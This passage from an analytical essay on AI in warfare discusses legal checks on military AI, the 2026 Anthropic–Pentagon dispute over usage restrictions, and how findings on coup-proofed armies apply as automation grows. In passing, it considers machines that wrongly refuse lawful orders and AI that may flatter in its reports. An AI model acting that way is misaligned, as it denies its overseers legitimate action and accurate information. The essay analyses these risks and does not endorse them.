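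O'Keefe and colleagues regard slower adoption as perhaps the most serious objection to their proposal. If a government may use only AI that has passed a legal test, a foreign rival without that restriction could field its systems first. They are optimistic that a well-designed requirement would avoid this, but leave the design for later work.

No published wargame or trial seems to have measured these drawbacks, so their size is unknown. Researchers could measure them by running the same battle with and without the legal check and counting the lawful orders lost, the minutes added and the unlawful orders stopped. A fair comparison would also include the delays caused by a ruler who insists on approving everything himself.

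### Anthropic and the Defense Department

A dispute in early 2026 showed that companies can also try to limit how a government uses AI in war. The US Department of Defense wanted its suppliers to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons and that the company could not in good conscience agree to the department's terms.

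The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department had no interest in either use. He said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that no company would dictate how the department made operational decisions. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic went to court.

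Horowitz finds Anthropic's view of the technology reasonable, and says that the Pentagon was neither using large language models in autonomous weapons nor discussing doing so. He thinks the dispute was needless because it concerned a request that the government might make one day. He also complains that nobody knows what "fully autonomous weapons" means. About 40 armed forces have used weapons with some automatic modes since the 1980s.

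Schneider suspects that surveillance was the real sticking point. He imagines the government answering that voters had elected it to do this work. He also asks what the law is worth if a defence secretary tells commanders to kill everybody on a boat and no inspector general remains to investigate. Horowitz replies that this would be a reason not to do business with the Pentagon at all, and is not specific to autonomous weapons.

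Neither the department nor Anthropic was asking for institution-deferring AI. Under an "any lawful use" standard, the AI would have no grounds to refuse if the department itself decided what was lawful. Anthropic's restrictions would have applied even to uses that Congress and the courts had approved, which would have put a private company in the place of the lawful authority. A legislature could settle the matter by writing such limits into law, and AI could then defer to the law instead of the supplier's contract.

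The dispute also gives a rough idea of the disadvantage in wartime. A government that drops a supplier has to test and connect a replacement, and in the middle of a campaign its staff would have to use unfamiliar tools in the meantime. A dictator might have forced the company to comply, but engineers under threat are also the people best placed to hide something in his software.

### Three stages of automation

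How far the evidence on human armies still applies depends on how much of the work machines have taken over.

| Finding about human armies | AI as adviser | Mixed human and machine forces | Mostly automated forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup-proofed armies fight worse | Applies | Applies to the human units and to operations that need them | Applies only if the ruler distrusts his suppliers or technicians |
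| Junior leaders with initiative help an army | Applies | Applies to the human units | Probably does not apply |
| Frightened officers hide bad news | Applies, but AI can check some reports | Applies to human reports | Mostly does not apply, but AI may flatter |
| Leaders who fear defeat choose wars better (disputed) | Applies as far as it ever did | Weaker, as casualties fall | Weaker still |
| Democracies fight with more allies (clearest since 1945) | Applies | Probably applies | Unknown |

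As long as AI only advises, soldiers do the fighting and can still overthrow the ruler. The findings on coup-proofing therefore apply almost in full. They favour the accountable state over a dictator who fears his officers, but not over an autocracy without that fear, such as North Vietnam. AI could help the dictator watch his officers, and if it caught plotters reliably, he might dare to let the others train together. But if it wrongly flagged 1 percent of 10,000 officers, he would have 100 innocent suspects and might purge them all.

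When forces mix human and machine units, the accountable state keeps a smaller lead. In the five-unit example, a ruler with three machine units and two coup-proofed human units succeeded 36 percent of the time. An accountable state with the same mix, whose machines wrongly refuse 2 percent of their orders, would succeed 56 percent of the time. This lead depends on having equally good machines. If slow testing left the accountable state with older equipment, so that each of its five units did its part only 80 percent of the time, it would succeed 33 percent of the time, less often than the ruler. While the ruler's forces are mixed, officers who expect machines to replace them may also move against him before that happens.

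The best-supported finding, that coup-proofing weakens armies, mostly stops applying once machines do most of the fighting, if the ruler trusts the people who build and run them. If the two states' machines are otherwise equal, he might have a slight edge in battle, because the accountable state's machines could refuse a lawful order by mistake and his would not. The accountable state would have to rely on choosing its wars better, correcting its plans and having allies. The historical evidence for these advantages is weaker or more disputed, so it does not clearly favour either state.

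A short war might favour the side whose machines act without hesitation, while a long one would give allies time to arrive and institutions time to replace a failing leader. Democracies' advantage has historically shrunk as wars went on, but if that happened because voters tired of casualties, it might not happen in a war fought mainly by machines.
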